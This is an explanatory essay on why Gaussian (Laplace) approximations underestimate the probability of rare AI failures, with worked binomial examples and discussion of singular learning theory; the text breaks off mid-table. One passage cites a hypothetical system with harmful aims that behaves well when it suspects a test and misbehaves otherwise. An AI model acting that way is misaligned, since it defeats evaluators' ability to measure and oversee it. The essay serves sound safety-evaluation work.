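# Why a locally fitted Gaussian can underestimate the probability of rare AI failures, and what to use instead

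## Rare failures and the Gaussian fitted at a peak

A Laplace approximation replaces a more complicated distribution with a Gaussian, or bell curve. The Gaussian is centred at the original distribution's peak, and its width depends on how sharply the logarithm of the original density curves there. Pierre-Simon Laplace published the underlying method in 1774 as a way to approximate integrals, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in the early 1990s. The approximation takes little computation, since it needs only a peak and a curvature, and it often describes the middle of a distribution well.

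Evaluators of AI systems often care more about the tail of a distribution than its middle. They want to know the failure rate, which is the probability that one use of the system, drawn from a stated distribution of uses, ends in a defined failure, such as giving usable instructions for making a toxic gas. For severe failures this rate ought to be tiny, and an approximation that works well in the middle of a distribution can misjudge tiny probabilities by many orders of magnitude.

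### Small rates at large scale

A failure rate of one in a million gives about 1,000 failures over a billion uses. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If each message counts as one use, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 2,500 times a day. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that large-scale use can make unlikely events certain to happen eventually, and that in settings such as medical infrastructure even one failure can be unacceptable.

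Testing happens at a much smaller scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries. A set of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including a failure that occurs once in a million uses. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues ran a larger test in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using a new model to regenerate the next response in conversations from an earlier deployment. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several models, enough to expect about one failure at a rate of one in a million. OpenAI also calculated that a failure needs a true rate of about 0.003%, or 30 in a million, to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in roughly 100,000 conversations.

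When the true failure rate is far smaller than one divided by the number of tests, the observed fraction of failures is almost always zero, which cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰ (Wu and Hilton, 2024, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*). Deliberately searching for bad inputs can also fail to find any. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a particularly difficult case, in which a system with harmful aims behaves well whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves only on the rare occasions when it misjudges whether it is being tested. An evaluator who has seen few or no failures therefore has to extrapolate from the part of a distribution that the data cover to the part they do not, and a Gaussian is an obvious shape to try.

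### Posterior, peak, curvature and tail

Suppose an AI fails 2 of 10 tests. Its failure rate r could be 0.2, but it could also be 0.1 or 0.4. The posterior is the probability distribution over r given these results. If every rate between 0 and 1 was equally plausible before the tests (a "flat prior"), the posterior density is proportional to r²(1 − r)⁸.

The peak of this posterior is at r = 0.2, the most plausible value. Curvature is the second derivative of the log density at the peak, and it measures how sharply the log density bends there. Here it is −62.5. If the evaluator had seen 20 failures in 100 tests, the peak would still be at 0.2, but the curvature would be −625, because ten times as much data makes rates away from 0.2 much less plausible. The tail is the region far from the peak, where probabilities are small. Rates above one half are in the upper tail of the 10-test posterior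 and have a combined probability of 3.3%.

An error in a tail can look negligible or severe depending on how it is measured. If the true failure rate is one in a million and the estimate is one in a billion, the absolute error, the difference between estimate and truth, is a little under one in a million, too small to see on any ordinary plot. The relative error, that difference divided by the truth, is −99.9%, because the estimate implies one failure in a billion uses where there will be about 1,000. An underestimate cannot have a relative error beyond −100%, so the ratio of truth to estimate, which is 1,000 in this example, is often more informative.

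### From a log density to a Gaussian

Let x be the quantity of interest, p(x) its density and m the location of the peak. The derivation starts with the logarithm, f(x) = log p(x). A posterior density is a likelihood times a prior, divided by a constant that is often hard to compute. Dividing by that constant only shifts f(x) vertically by a fixed amount. This shift does not change the location of the peak or the curvature, so the approximation does not require the constant.

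The next step is a Taylor expansion of f around m, which describes a smooth function near one point by its derivatives at that point:

f(x) = f(m) + f′(m)(x − m) + ½ f″(m)(x − m)² + ⅙ f‴(m)(x − m)³ + …

At a peak the slope f′(m) is zero, so the second term vanishes. The second derivative f″(m) is negative, because the curve bends downward; call its size h, so that h = −f″(m). Now drop the cubic term and everything after it:

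f(x) ≈ f(m) − ½ h (x − m)²

Exponentiating both sides undoes the logarithm:

p(x) ≈ p(m) · exp(−½ h (x − m)²)

Rescaling this so that the total probability is one gives a Gaussian with mean m and variance 1/h. Its standard deviation is 1/√h, so a sharply curved peak gives a narrow Gaussian. With several unknowns, the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) replaces f″(m), and the inverse of its negative is the covariance matrix. In the 10-test example, h is 62.5, so the standard deviation is 0.126.

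This procedure keeps only m and h, and every other feature of the result comes from dropping the remaining terms. The result is symmetric, for example, because the cubic term, which has opposite signs on the two sides of the peak, is the first that can make them differ, and it is dropped along with all the later terms. The 10-test posterior is quite lopsided, with a long slope toward high rates and a hard stop at zero. Its Laplace approximation gives about 6% of the probability to negative failure rates, which are impossible, and only 0.9% to rates above one half, when the correct figure is 3.3%. *Fisher and Bayes* (2026), a paper on gravitational-wave inference, describes the approximation as "symmetric and unimodal by construction", meaning that it has this shape whatever the shape of the true posterior.

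The thin tails also come from keeping only the quadratic term, which makes the log density fall with the square of the distance from the peak, without end. A Gaussian gives a value more than 5 standard deviations above its mean a probability of about 3 in 10 million, and a value more than 10 above it about 8 in 10²⁴. These tiny probabilities come from extending over the whole line a parabola that matches the log density at one point, and no observations that far out support them. The survey *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) identifies the method's main weakness as being purely local, since it depends only on the curvature around the optimum. The usual defence of the method is the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which shows that, under regularity conditions, a posterior approaches a Gaussian as the data grow without limit.

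### Student's t, with three degrees of freedom

How much can the dropped terms matter? Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom gives a clean answer, because every number in it is computable. It is bell-shaped and symmetric around zero, with a density proportional to (1 + x²/3)⁻². Symmetry rules out a cubic term, so whatever goes wrong is down to the tails alone. Its log density, up to a constant, is

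f(x) = −2 log(1 + x²/3) = −⅔ x² + x⁴/9 − …

The quadratic term gives h = 4/3, so the fitted Gaussian has variance 3/4 and standard deviation 0.866. The true standard deviation is √3, or about 1.73, exactly twice as large. They differ because the standard deviation depends on the whole distribution, including values far from zero, while the curvature depends only on the distribution's shape very close to zero.

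An analyst could also fit a Gaussian by giving it the true variance. That is a different Gaussian and not a Laplace approximation, and the comparison is instructive:

| Probability of exceeding | True value | Gaussian with matched variance | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.023 |
| 3.46 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.00003 |
| 5.20 | 0.0069 | 0.0013 | 1 in a billion |
| 8.66 | 0.0016 | 3 in 10 million | 8 in 10²⁴ |

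The variance-matched Gaussian is too high at first, roughly right at two standard deviations, and then too low by a growing factor, which reaches about 5,600 at 8.66, the last row. The Laplace approximation is too low in every row, by a factor of about 2 × 10²⁰ in the last. Both estimates have practically the same absolute error there, 0.0016.

The Gaussian underestimates the tail probability because its log density, a parabola, falls too fast. Between zero and 8.66, the true log density falls by 6.5, while the parabola falls by 50. Keeping a few more terms of the series would not fix this, because the series converges only within 1.73 of the peak, and beyond that distance extra terms make the approximation worse.

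The Laplace approximation can also overestimate the probability of rare values. Suppose we change two signs in the formula, so that the density is proportional to (1 − x²/3)² between −1.73 and 1.73 and zero elsewhere. The peak is still at zero and h is still 4/3, so the Laplace approximation is the same Gaussian. It gives values above 1.73 a probability of 2.3%, but their true probability is zero. An evaluator cannot tell from the peak and curvature alone whether the estimate is too low or too high, because that depends on the tail.

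### Where evaluators fit Gaussians

People use Gaussians in AI evaluation to describe at least three things: the posterior of a failure rate, the spread of risk across queries, and a model's internal activations. They choose the centre and width differently in each case, and the Gaussian is normally a Laplace approximation only for the posterior. Other Gaussians can also be fitted to a posterior. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) compares two Gaussian fits to the same skewed posterior and finds that their means differ, because the Laplace approximation must be centred at the peak.

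**The posterior of a failure rate.** For k failures in n tests, with a flat prior and an observed fraction q = k/n strictly between 0 and 1, the derivation above gives a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). This is also the standard error of a proportion, which textbooks derive from the central limit theorem, a result about how averages vary from one sample to the next. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that most language model evaluations with error bars base them on that theorem, and that several recent works recommend or use this formula. An evaluator who reports a failure rate "plus or minus one standard error" is therefore also reporting the width of a Laplace approximation. Bowyer et al. accept these error bars for benchmarks with thousands of examples but oppose them for small benchmarks, where they are usually too narrow.

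Researchers in the field also use explicit Laplace approximations for other unknowns. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, applies one to item response theory, a statistical model that separates an AI model's ability from the difficulty of each benchmark question, using data on 12 models and 29,309 questions. For ability, predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by about 0.05 to 0.07 on average. When he let two properties of each question vary together, its difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, the average difference rose to between 0.18 and 0.26, and fitting with ten times as much data did not reduce it. He attributes this to the two quantities being multiplied together in the model, and holding one fixed reduced the difference to about 0.08. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses a Laplace approximation to choose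 the width of a prior.

Other evaluators do not use the Gaussian. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Beta distributions, the family that includes r²(1 − r)⁸. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) computes a posterior for the pass rate of the worst prompt in a benchmark, on the grounds that this rate is what matters when a single failure has serious consequences. None of these works uses a Laplace approximation to certify a system against catastrophic failure.

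Some queries are far more dangerous than others. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that one randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A Gaussian can describe how this probability varies across queries. Unlike the spread of a posterior, this variation does not shrink as data accumulate, because it reflects real differences between queries rather than uncertainty about one number. Jones and colleagues include such a fit as a baseline. They take a double logarithm of each elicitation probability, fit a Gaussian to the resulting scores using their mean and standard deviation, and forecast the elicitation probability of the riskiest query in a deployment of 10,000 to 90,000 queries from at most 1,000 test queries. The Gaussian forecast was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for a method that uses only the ten highest scores.

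**A model's internal activations.** Activations are the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. Wu and Hilton study small language models that always output the token (a word or word fragment) with the highest score. For a chosen rare token, they measure how far its score falls below the highest one and estimate the mean and standard deviation of that gap over many inputs. They then use a Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation to estimate the probability that the gap closes. They intend this as a simple baseline. The Alignment Research Center sketches a more ambitious version that passes a Gaussian through the network, matching the mean and covariance at each layer. Parulekar and Liu warn that the activations of language models have heavy tails dominated by outliers. Because these fits match the variance, the matched-variance column of the Student's t table is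 the relevant one. The factor of 5,600 there is much smaller than 10²⁰, but an underestimate of that size can still lead to a prediction of no failures when there would be thousands.

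## What the Bernstein–von Mises theorem does and does not guarantee

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is the usual defence of the Laplace approximation. It concerns the posterior for an unknown quantity θ, such as a failure rate, given n independent observations. As n goes to infinity, the total variation distance between this posterior and a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and variance 1/(nI) approaches zero. Here θ̂ is the value of θ that makes the observations most likely, and I is the Fisher information, which is the average curvature that one observation contributes to the log likelihood, taken as positive. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

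For a failure rate r, the Fisher information is 1/(r(1 − r)), so the Gaussian has standard deviation √(r(1 − r)/n). A Laplace approximation differs slightly because its centre and curvature come from the whole posterior, including the prior. The difference shrinks with more data, since every observation adds to the log likelihood while the prior's contribution stays the same size. *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?* (Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick, 2025) gives the corresponding result for Laplace approximations, which holds under standard conditions even when the statistical model is wrong.

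### The conditions

The theorem describes the posterior only in the limit of unlimited data, and it gives no sample size at which the Gaussian becomes good enough. For rare failures, the number of tests is a poor guide to the Gaussian's accuracy, because the shape of the posterior depends mostly on the number of failures. With a flat prior and k failures, the posterior's skewness (a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a Gaussian) is about 2/√(k + 1), whether the failures came from 1,000 tests or a million. That is about 0.6 after 10 failures and 0.2 after 99.

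The theorem assumes that the number of unknowns, d, stays fixed as the number of observations, n, grows. In many modern models d grows with n, and the Gaussian is then accurate in general only if d²/n goes to zero, as Katsevich and Katsevich (2026) explain in *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold*. With 10,000 observations, d²/n is 0.01 for 10 unknowns and 1 for 100. The posterior generally concentrates around its peak only if d/n goes to zero. Katsevich and Katsevich derive corrected approximations for cases where d/n goes to zero but d²/n does not.

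The theorem requires identifiability, meaning that different values of θ predict different data. Suppose a system can fail in two mutually exclusive ways, with rates a and b, and the grader records only whether a failure happened. The evaluator can estimate a + b from the tests, but not a or b separately. The posterior stays spread out along a line where a + b is constant, however many tests the evaluator runs.

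The theorem also requires the true value to lie inside the range of possible values, not at its edge. A system that never fails has a failure rate of zero, which is at the edge. Bochkina and Green (2014), in *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models*, prove that the posterior in such cases has components shaped like gamma distributions, which lie entirely on one side of the edge and narrow in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

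A simple case shows why the Gaussian fails there. After n tests without a failure, and with a flat prior, the posterior density is proportional to (1 − r)ⁿ. This density is highest at r = 0, where its logarithm has a slope of −n. The Laplace approximation assumes a slope of zero at the peak, so it does not apply. A true rate of one in a million is strictly inside the range, but 1,000 tests will almost always produce no failures and therefore give this same posterior.

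Finally, the log likelihood must curve downward at the peak in every direction. A density proportional to exp(−nx⁴) has a peak at zero, but the second derivative of its log density is zero there. A Laplace approximation would therefore have infinite width for every n, although the real distribution narrows as n grows. The prior only needs to be continuous and positive around the true value, because no amount of data can give posterior probability to a value that the prior excludes.

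### Absolute error, not relative error

Total variation distance measures absolute error, so even a small distance can be uninformative about rare events. Suppose the distance between a posterior and its Gaussian approximation is 0.01, which is good by ordinary standards. If the Gaussian assigns a probability of one in a million to failure rates above some limit, the true posterior probability could be anything from zero to about 1%, which is 10,000 times the Gaussian's figure.

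Kasprzak and colleagues turn the limit theorem into bounds that an analyst can compute for a particular data set. They bound the total variation distance, the error in the posterior mean and the error in the covariance. The bounds do not require knowledge of the true parameter or a log-concave posterior (one whose log density curves downward everywhere). In simplified form, the bound on total variation distance is

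A/√n + (a term for the Gaussian's tail) + B · n^(d/2) · exp(−nκ)

The first term covers a ball around the peak, where a bound on the third derivative limits how far the log density can depart from a parabola. The other two cover everything outside the ball. κ measures how much worse parameter values out there fit the data, per observation. If κ is small, the last term can be very large until there are many observations. With five unknowns and κ = 0.01, for example, n^(d/2) · exp(−nκ) is about 1,400 at 1,000 observations and about 0.00005 at 3,000.

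Once n is large enough, the first term usually dominates. It is of order d/√n for total variation distance and for the mean of the rescaled posterior, and d^1.5/√n for the covariance. The order d/√n cannot be improved in general. In a logistic regression with five unknowns, the bounds on the mean and covariance became tight at about 10,000 observations.

The bounds take longer to compute as the number of unknowns rises, because computing them requires a search for the largest third derivative near the peak. On a laptop, computing the mean and covariance bounds at 51 sample sizes took about 1.5 minutes with one unknown, 10 minutes with five and 147 minutes with nine. Computing the bounds exactly this way is therefore infeasible for a model with millions of unknowns.

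Even a computable bound is of limited use for rare events. Kasprzak and colleagues explain how to build a region that contains at least 1 − α of the posterior probability, but their method works only if the bound on total variation distance is smaller than α. With one unknown parameter and a bound of exactly 1/√n, an α of one in a million would require more than a trillion observations. The Gaussian may be accurate with far fewer, but this bound would not guarantee it.

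Another classical result does limit relative error. When Laplace's method is used to estimate the constant that makes a posterior's total probability equal one, the relative error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *On the Tightness of the Laplace Approximation for Statistical Inference* (Bilodeau, Tang and Stringer, 2022) proves that this rate cannot be improved even for coin flips with a flat prior. However, the constant is an integral over the whole distribution, and the middle contributes nearly all of it. For the posterior after 2 failures in 10 tests, Laplace's estimate of the constant is only 5% too high, but the approximation puts 73% too little probability on failure rates above one half.

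### Thresholds at different distances

The theorem does control relative error at a fixed number of standard deviations from the peak. The Gaussian probability of being more than 3 standard deviations above the mean is always 0.00135, so an absolute error that goes to zero eventually becomes small by comparison. But evaluators usually care about a fixed failure rate, such as one in 10,000. As tests accumulate, the standard deviation shrinks, so a fixed threshold ends up more standard deviations from the peak.

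Dudley and Haughton (2002), in *Asymptotic normality with small relative errors of posterior probabilities of half-spaces*, separate the possibilities by how the distance between the best estimate and the threshold changes with n:

- **Near the peak**, the distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, so the threshold stays within a bounded number of standard deviations. The classical theory applies here.
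- **At intermediate distance**, the distance still goes to zero, but more slowly than 1/√n. The threshold drifts outward when measured in standard deviations.
- **At fixed distance**, the threshold and the best estimate stay apart, and the posterior probability beyond the threshold falls exponentially with n.

Distance from the peak matters because of the cubic term that the Laplace approximation drops. With n observations, the log density at distance x from the peak is roughly −½nhx² + ncx³, where h and c now describe one observation. At a few standard deviations, x is proportional to 1/√n, so the cubic term is also proportional to 1/√n and shrinks toward zero as n grows. It stops being negligible when x reaches about n^(−1/3), or about n^(1/6) standard deviations, apart from a constant that depends on the model. The range where the cubic term is negligible grows very slowly, since n^(1/6)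 is 1.9 for 50 observations, 4.1 for 5,000 and 10 for a million.

Dudley and Haughton tested the classical Gaussian on binomial data, where the exact answer is computable. In one case, with 44 successes in 50 trials, they computed the posterior probability that the success rate is at most 0.7. This is the probability that a system with 6 failures in 50 tests has a true failure rate of at least 30%. They used the standard Jeffreys prior, which gives somewhat more weight to rates near zero and one than a flat prior does. The exact probability is 0.00137, or about 1 in 730. The Gaussian gives about 1 in 12,000, which is 94% too low.

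Their Gaussian is centred at the observed rate of 0.88, and the curvature of the log posterior there sets its width. A strict Laplace approximation, centred at the posterior's peak of about 0.888, does worse, with an error of about 99%. With a flat prior, the classical Gaussian's error is still 98%.

As the number of trials grows, Dudley and Haughton move the observed rate gradually toward 0.7, which keeps the threshold at an intermediate distance. The error then falls slowly. With 3,671 successes in 5,000 trials, the exact probability is about 5 in 100 million, and the classical Gaussian estimate is still 53% too low.

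In another test they held the observed rate at 0.74, so that the threshold of 0.7 stayed at a fixed distance. This time the error grew with the amount of data:

| Trials | Successes | Distance to threshold, in standard deviations | Exact probability that the success rate is at most 0.7 | Error of the classical Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37 | 0.6 | 0.273 | −4% |
| 200 | 148 | 1.3 | 0.107 | −7% |
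| 500 | 370 | 2.0 | 0.024 | −14% |
| 1,000 | 740 | 2.9 | 0.0026 | −24% |
| 5,000 | 3,700 | 6.4 | 2 in 10 billion | −71% |

More data makes the Gaussian worse here because both probabilities fall exponentially, but at different speeds. Let q be the observed rate and t the threshold. Apart from slowly changing factors, the exact probability falls as exp(−nD), where

D = q log(q/t) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − t))

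For q = 0.74 and t = 0.7, D is 0.00392. The Gaussian replaces D with (q − t)²/(2q(1 − q)), which is 0.00416. The difference is 0.00024 per trial, and the exponent multiplies it by n. After 5,000 trials the exponents differ by about 1.2, so the Gaussian's probability is smaller than the true one by a factor of more than 3.

On the other side of the peak, the Gaussian overestimates the probability. The true probability that the success rate is at least 0.78 has an exact exponent of 0.00448 per trial, so it falls faster than the Gaussian estimate. After 5,000 trials, the Gaussian estimate is about five times the true probability. Evaluators are usually more interested in failure rates above the observed one, and the Gaussian underestimates the probability of those rates when failures are uncommon.

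Few decisions would depend on whether a probability is 2 in 10 billion or a third of that. Confusing 1 in 730 with 1 in 12,000 is more serious, and it can happen with ordinary data. Dudley and Haughton also give formulas that are much more accurate than the classical Gaussian because they use the height of the likelihood at the threshold instead of extrapolating from the peak.

### Do the conditions hold for a neural network?

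So far the unknown has been a single rate, but researchers also apply Laplace approximations to the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. The posterior over weights describes which weights are plausible given the training data. Averaging the network's predictions over that posterior should give probabilities that account for uncertainty about the weights, including the probability that a particular input leads to a failure.

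Neural networks are not identifiable, because swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's outputs. In a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves every output unchanged. The log likelihood stays constant as that number varies, so the curvature condition fails too. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that the Fisher information matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at all nontrivial weights.

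Statisticians call a model singular if it is not identifiable or if its Fisher information is degenerate. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe how such models learn. For example, suppose a network with two weights, a and b, outputs a·b·x for an input x, and the correct output is always zero. The network is right whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best weights form a cross instead of a point. The average squared error is proportional to a²b², and its curvature is zero in every direction at the centre of the cross, where a = b = 0.

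This changes how much of the weight space has low error. If a and b both lie between 0 and 1, the weights with a²b² below one millionth fill about 0.8% of the square. With an ordinary bowl-shaped error, a² + b², the share is about 0.00008%, or 10,000 times less. A Gaussian placed at one point on the cross misses most of the low-error region.

Watanabe's theory measures the effect with the learning coefficient, λ. The volume of weights with error below a small value t shrinks roughly as t^λ. In a regular model with d weights, λ is d/2. In the two-weight example it is 1/2 instead of 1. Murfet and colleagues estimated λ at between 0.52 and 0.56 for a small network with 21 weights, for which the regular value would be 10.5. The region of good weights in such a model is much larger than the number of weights would suggest, and it has a different shape. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction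 to the field for mathematicians, notes that the limiting posterior of a singular model is in general not Gaussian.

The number of weights is also a problem. If d²/n has to be small, a regular model with a billion weights would need far more than 10¹⁸ observations. Spokoiny (2022), in *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation*, partly addresses this with error bounds that depend on an "effective dimension", which a strong prior can make much smaller than the number of unknowns. But he assumes that the log likelihood is at least weakly concave, which rules out the separate peaks that networks tend to have. *Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) treats even a network with two hidden neurons as having a posterior with several peaks.

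*Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) nevertheless cites the 1/n error rate and argues that the approximation is even more accurate in deep learning because the training set is large. That rate holds under regularity conditions that neural networks violate. The coin-flip results also show that an approximation can estimate the total probability well and the tail poorly.

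Singular learning theory gives strong reasons to distrust the Gaussian, but it does not yet give evaluators a formula for the probability of a rare failure in a large model. The theory is exact for Bayesian learning, but real networks are trained by gradient descent. The learning coefficient is also hard to calculate. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds, even though its networks have just three layers.

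### The practical case for Laplace approximations

Many people who use Laplace approximations on neural networks know this. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) calls the approximation "egregiously inappropriate" for neural networks while noting its resurgence in deep learning. It is popular because it takes little compute and works on networks that are already trained. *Laplace Redux* (2021) argued for it as a general tool for adding uncertainty to predictions and choosing between models. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) describes it as a "pragmatic, local posterior estimate around one trained solution" and judges it by the predictions that result. On this view, a Gaussian that is a poor fit to the posterior over the weights can still be useful if its predictions are sensible.

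Computing the exact curvature of a network's log posterior usually takes too much computation, and the log posterior may curve upward in some directions, in which case no Gaussian exists. A common substitute, the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, never gives upward curvature. It still leaves flat directions, where the prior alone determines the Gaussian's width. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that the prior's precision controls the scale of the Gaussian and that practitioners can choose it using a validation set. The tail of the fitted posterior then depends partly on a setting chosen to suit typical examples.

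Even with these repairs, the plain version can produce very poor predictions. Suppose the Gaussian for the two-weight network is centred at a = 1, b = 0. At that point, the data limit b to about 1/√n and do not limit a at all. At a = 3, the data limit b to about 1/(3√n), because errors in b have three times the effect. The Gaussian's width in b is still about 1/√n there, so networks drawn from it with a = 3 typically have outputs three times too large.

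Murfet and colleagues measured this kind of damage in networks that were tiny. They compared the trained network alone, a Laplace approximation over its last layer or last two layers, and Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method that follows the actual shape of the posterior. They scored each method by the slope of its prediction error against 1/n, where lower is better. In a network with ReLU in its final part and one hidden layer before it, the slope was about 3 for the sampling method, 5 for the trained network alone, 1,121 for the last-layer Laplace approximation and infinite for the two-layer one. The straight-line fit was looser for the Laplace results, but the differences are too large for that to explain.

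The usual remedy is to replace the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights before making predictions. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) traces this linearised version to a 2019 proposal for curing the "severe underfitting" of the plain Laplace approximation. It works in the two-weight example because the linearised output near a = 1, b = 0 is b·x, which changes in a do not affect. But a linear function of Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian, so linearisation guarantees that the network's raw outputs have the same thin tails as before.

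Recent comparisons mostly concern average performance. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) compares several Laplace variants with another approximation of the posterior, using the log likelihood of test data and the expected calibration error. The latter is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) reports that a method based on conformal prediction, which adjusts a model's stated uncertainty using held-out data, outperforms a baseline Laplace approximation.

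Calibration in language models can worsen when the questions change. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) tests a related method that puts a probability distribution over the weights added during fine-tuning. The method's calibration error was 5.7% on questions like those used in training, and between 11% and 20% on four more distant subjects. *Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) tests a method applied after training and reports lower calibration error than Bayesian-LoRA on five of six tasks, as well as improved calibration in a separate experiment on less familiar questions. However, unfamiliar inputs are a different problem from unlikely outcomes on familiar inputs.

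Like total variation distance, these scores are barely affected by errors in rare probabilities. Suppose a failure has a true probability of one in a million on every input and a model estimates it at one in a billion. Correcting the mistake would change the calibration error by at most one in a million and improve the expected log likelihood by about 6 millionths per prediction. A test set of 10,000 examples will contain no such failure 99% of the time, and the model that underestimates the risk then gets a very slightly better log likelihood than a model with the correct probability.

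## A worked example with three failures in 10,000 tests

A single failure rate is much simpler than a neural network's weights, so we can compute its posterior exactly. Suppose a system fails 3 of 10,000 independent tests, and its developer will not release it if the true failure rate is above 1 in 1,000. With a flat prior, what is the probability that the rate is above that limit?

### The exact answer and the Gaussian one

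The posterior density of the failure rate r is proportional to r³(1 − r)⁹⁹⁹⁷. When r is small, (1 − r)⁹⁹⁹⁷ is very close to exp(−10,000r), a simplification known as the Poisson approximation. It is easier to work with μ = 10,000r, the expected number of failures in 10,000 tests. The posterior density of μ is then proportional to μ³ exp(−μ), which is a gamma distribution with shape 4, and the limit of 1 in 1,000 becomes μ = 10. The probability of exceeding it is

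e⁻¹⁰ × (1 + 10 + 10²/2 + 10³/6) = 0.0103

or about 1 in 97. The calculation without the Poisson approximation also gives 0.0103.

The Laplace approximation uses the log density f(μ) = 3 log μ − μ. Its slope, 3/μ − 1, is zero at μ = 3, and its second derivative there is −1/3, so the Gaussian has mean 3 and standard deviation √3, or 1.73. As a failure rate, that is 0.0003 with a standard deviation of 0.000173, which an evaluator would report as "0.03% plus or minus 0.017%". The limit is 4.04 standard deviations above the peak, and the Gaussian gives a probability of 0.000027, or about 1 in 38,000, of exceeding it, which is about 390 times too low.

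The Gaussian also puts 4% of its probability on negative failure rates. Cutting that part off and rescaling the rest raises the estimate by only 4%. For very low failure rates, the Gaussian's probability is too high. It gives a 12% probability that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, when the correct figure is 1.9%. Overestimating the probability of low rates and underestimating the probability of high ones both make the system look safer than the data justify.

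Murray and Onken (2020) explain in their lecture notes that large datasets help because the Taylor series then only has to be accurate near the peak. Here the limit is too far from the peak. Between the two, the true log density falls by 3.4, while the parabola falls by 8.2. As with Student's t, extra terms would not help, because the series for log μ around 3 converges only up to μ = 6, which is below the limit.

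### The same fit on a log scale

Evaluators often plot or model small rates on a log scale. Fitting the Gaussian on that scale changes the Gaussian estimate of the probability that the rate exceeds 1 in 1,000. The exact probability is still 0.0103, because taking the log of both the rate and the threshold doesn't change which is larger.

A density measures probability per unit of the horizontal axis, so changing the axis changes the density. A small step in log μ covers a range of μ proportional to μ itself, and the density of u = log μ is therefore the density of μ multiplied by μ. This factor is called the Jacobian. The new log density is

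f(u) = 4u − exp(u)

Its peak is at exp(u) = 4, a failure rate of 4 in 10,000 instead of 3. The second derivative there is −4, so the standard deviation is 0.5. The limit is now log(10/4)/0.5 = 1.83 standard deviations above the peak, and the Gaussian gives a probability of 0.033, or 1 in 30. This is about 3 times too high, and more than 1,000 times the answer on the ordinary scale.

Software can make this choice without the user noticing. Stan, a widely used statistics program, fits the Gaussian on an unconstrained scale and then converts the results back, according to its manual page *Laplace Approximation*. *Laplace method and Jacobian of parameter transformation* (Vehtari, 2021) explains that for a quantity between 0 and 1, this scale is the log odds, log(r/(1 − r)). At small rates the log odds are almost the same as the log of the rate, so Stan's fit would give about 0.033 here. An evaluator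 using the textbook standard error would get 0.000027 from the same data, and both methods are correctly called Laplace approximations.

Vehtari's own example has 9 successes and 1 failure in 10 trials, with a flat prior. The exact probability that the failure rate is above one half is 0.0059. A Gaussian fitted to the rate gives 0.000012, which is again too low by a factor of several hundred, and one fitted to the log odds gives 0.019, which is again too high by a factor of about 3.

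Vehtari warns against leaving out the Jacobian when fitting on the transformed scale, which some software has offered as an option. In the three-failure example, this mistake would move the peak back to 3 in 10,000 and give a probability of 0.019 of exceeding the limit. That is closer to the truth than the 0.033 obtained with the Jacobian, but only by coincidence, because omitting the Jacobian has the same effect as replacing the flat prior with one proportional to 1/r. Gundersen (2019) uses this prior in *Laplace's Method*, in a textbook exercise by MacKay about the rate at which photons from a star reach a counter. With that prior, the exact probability of exceeding the limit is 0.0028, so 0.019 is about 7 times too high. A fit on the ordinary scale with the same prior gives about 8 in a billion, which is 360,000 times too low.

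The problem also affects neural networks. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) points out that different parameterisations of the same posterior peak give different approximate covariances, and that this can make Laplace approximations unstable in practice.

*Geometric Gaussian Approximations of Probability Distributions* (2025) uses the name "reparametrised Gaussian approximation" for a Gaussian fitted on one smooth, invertible scale and transformed back to another. There are infinitely many such scales, and the table compares four for the three-failure example, where the exact answer is 0.0103. The last column describes the skew of the log density at the peak, in the direction of higher failure rates.

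| Scale of the fit | Peak, as a failure rate | Probability of exceeding 1 in 1,000 | Error | Skew at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 3 in 10,000 | 0.000027 | 390 times too low | +1.15 |
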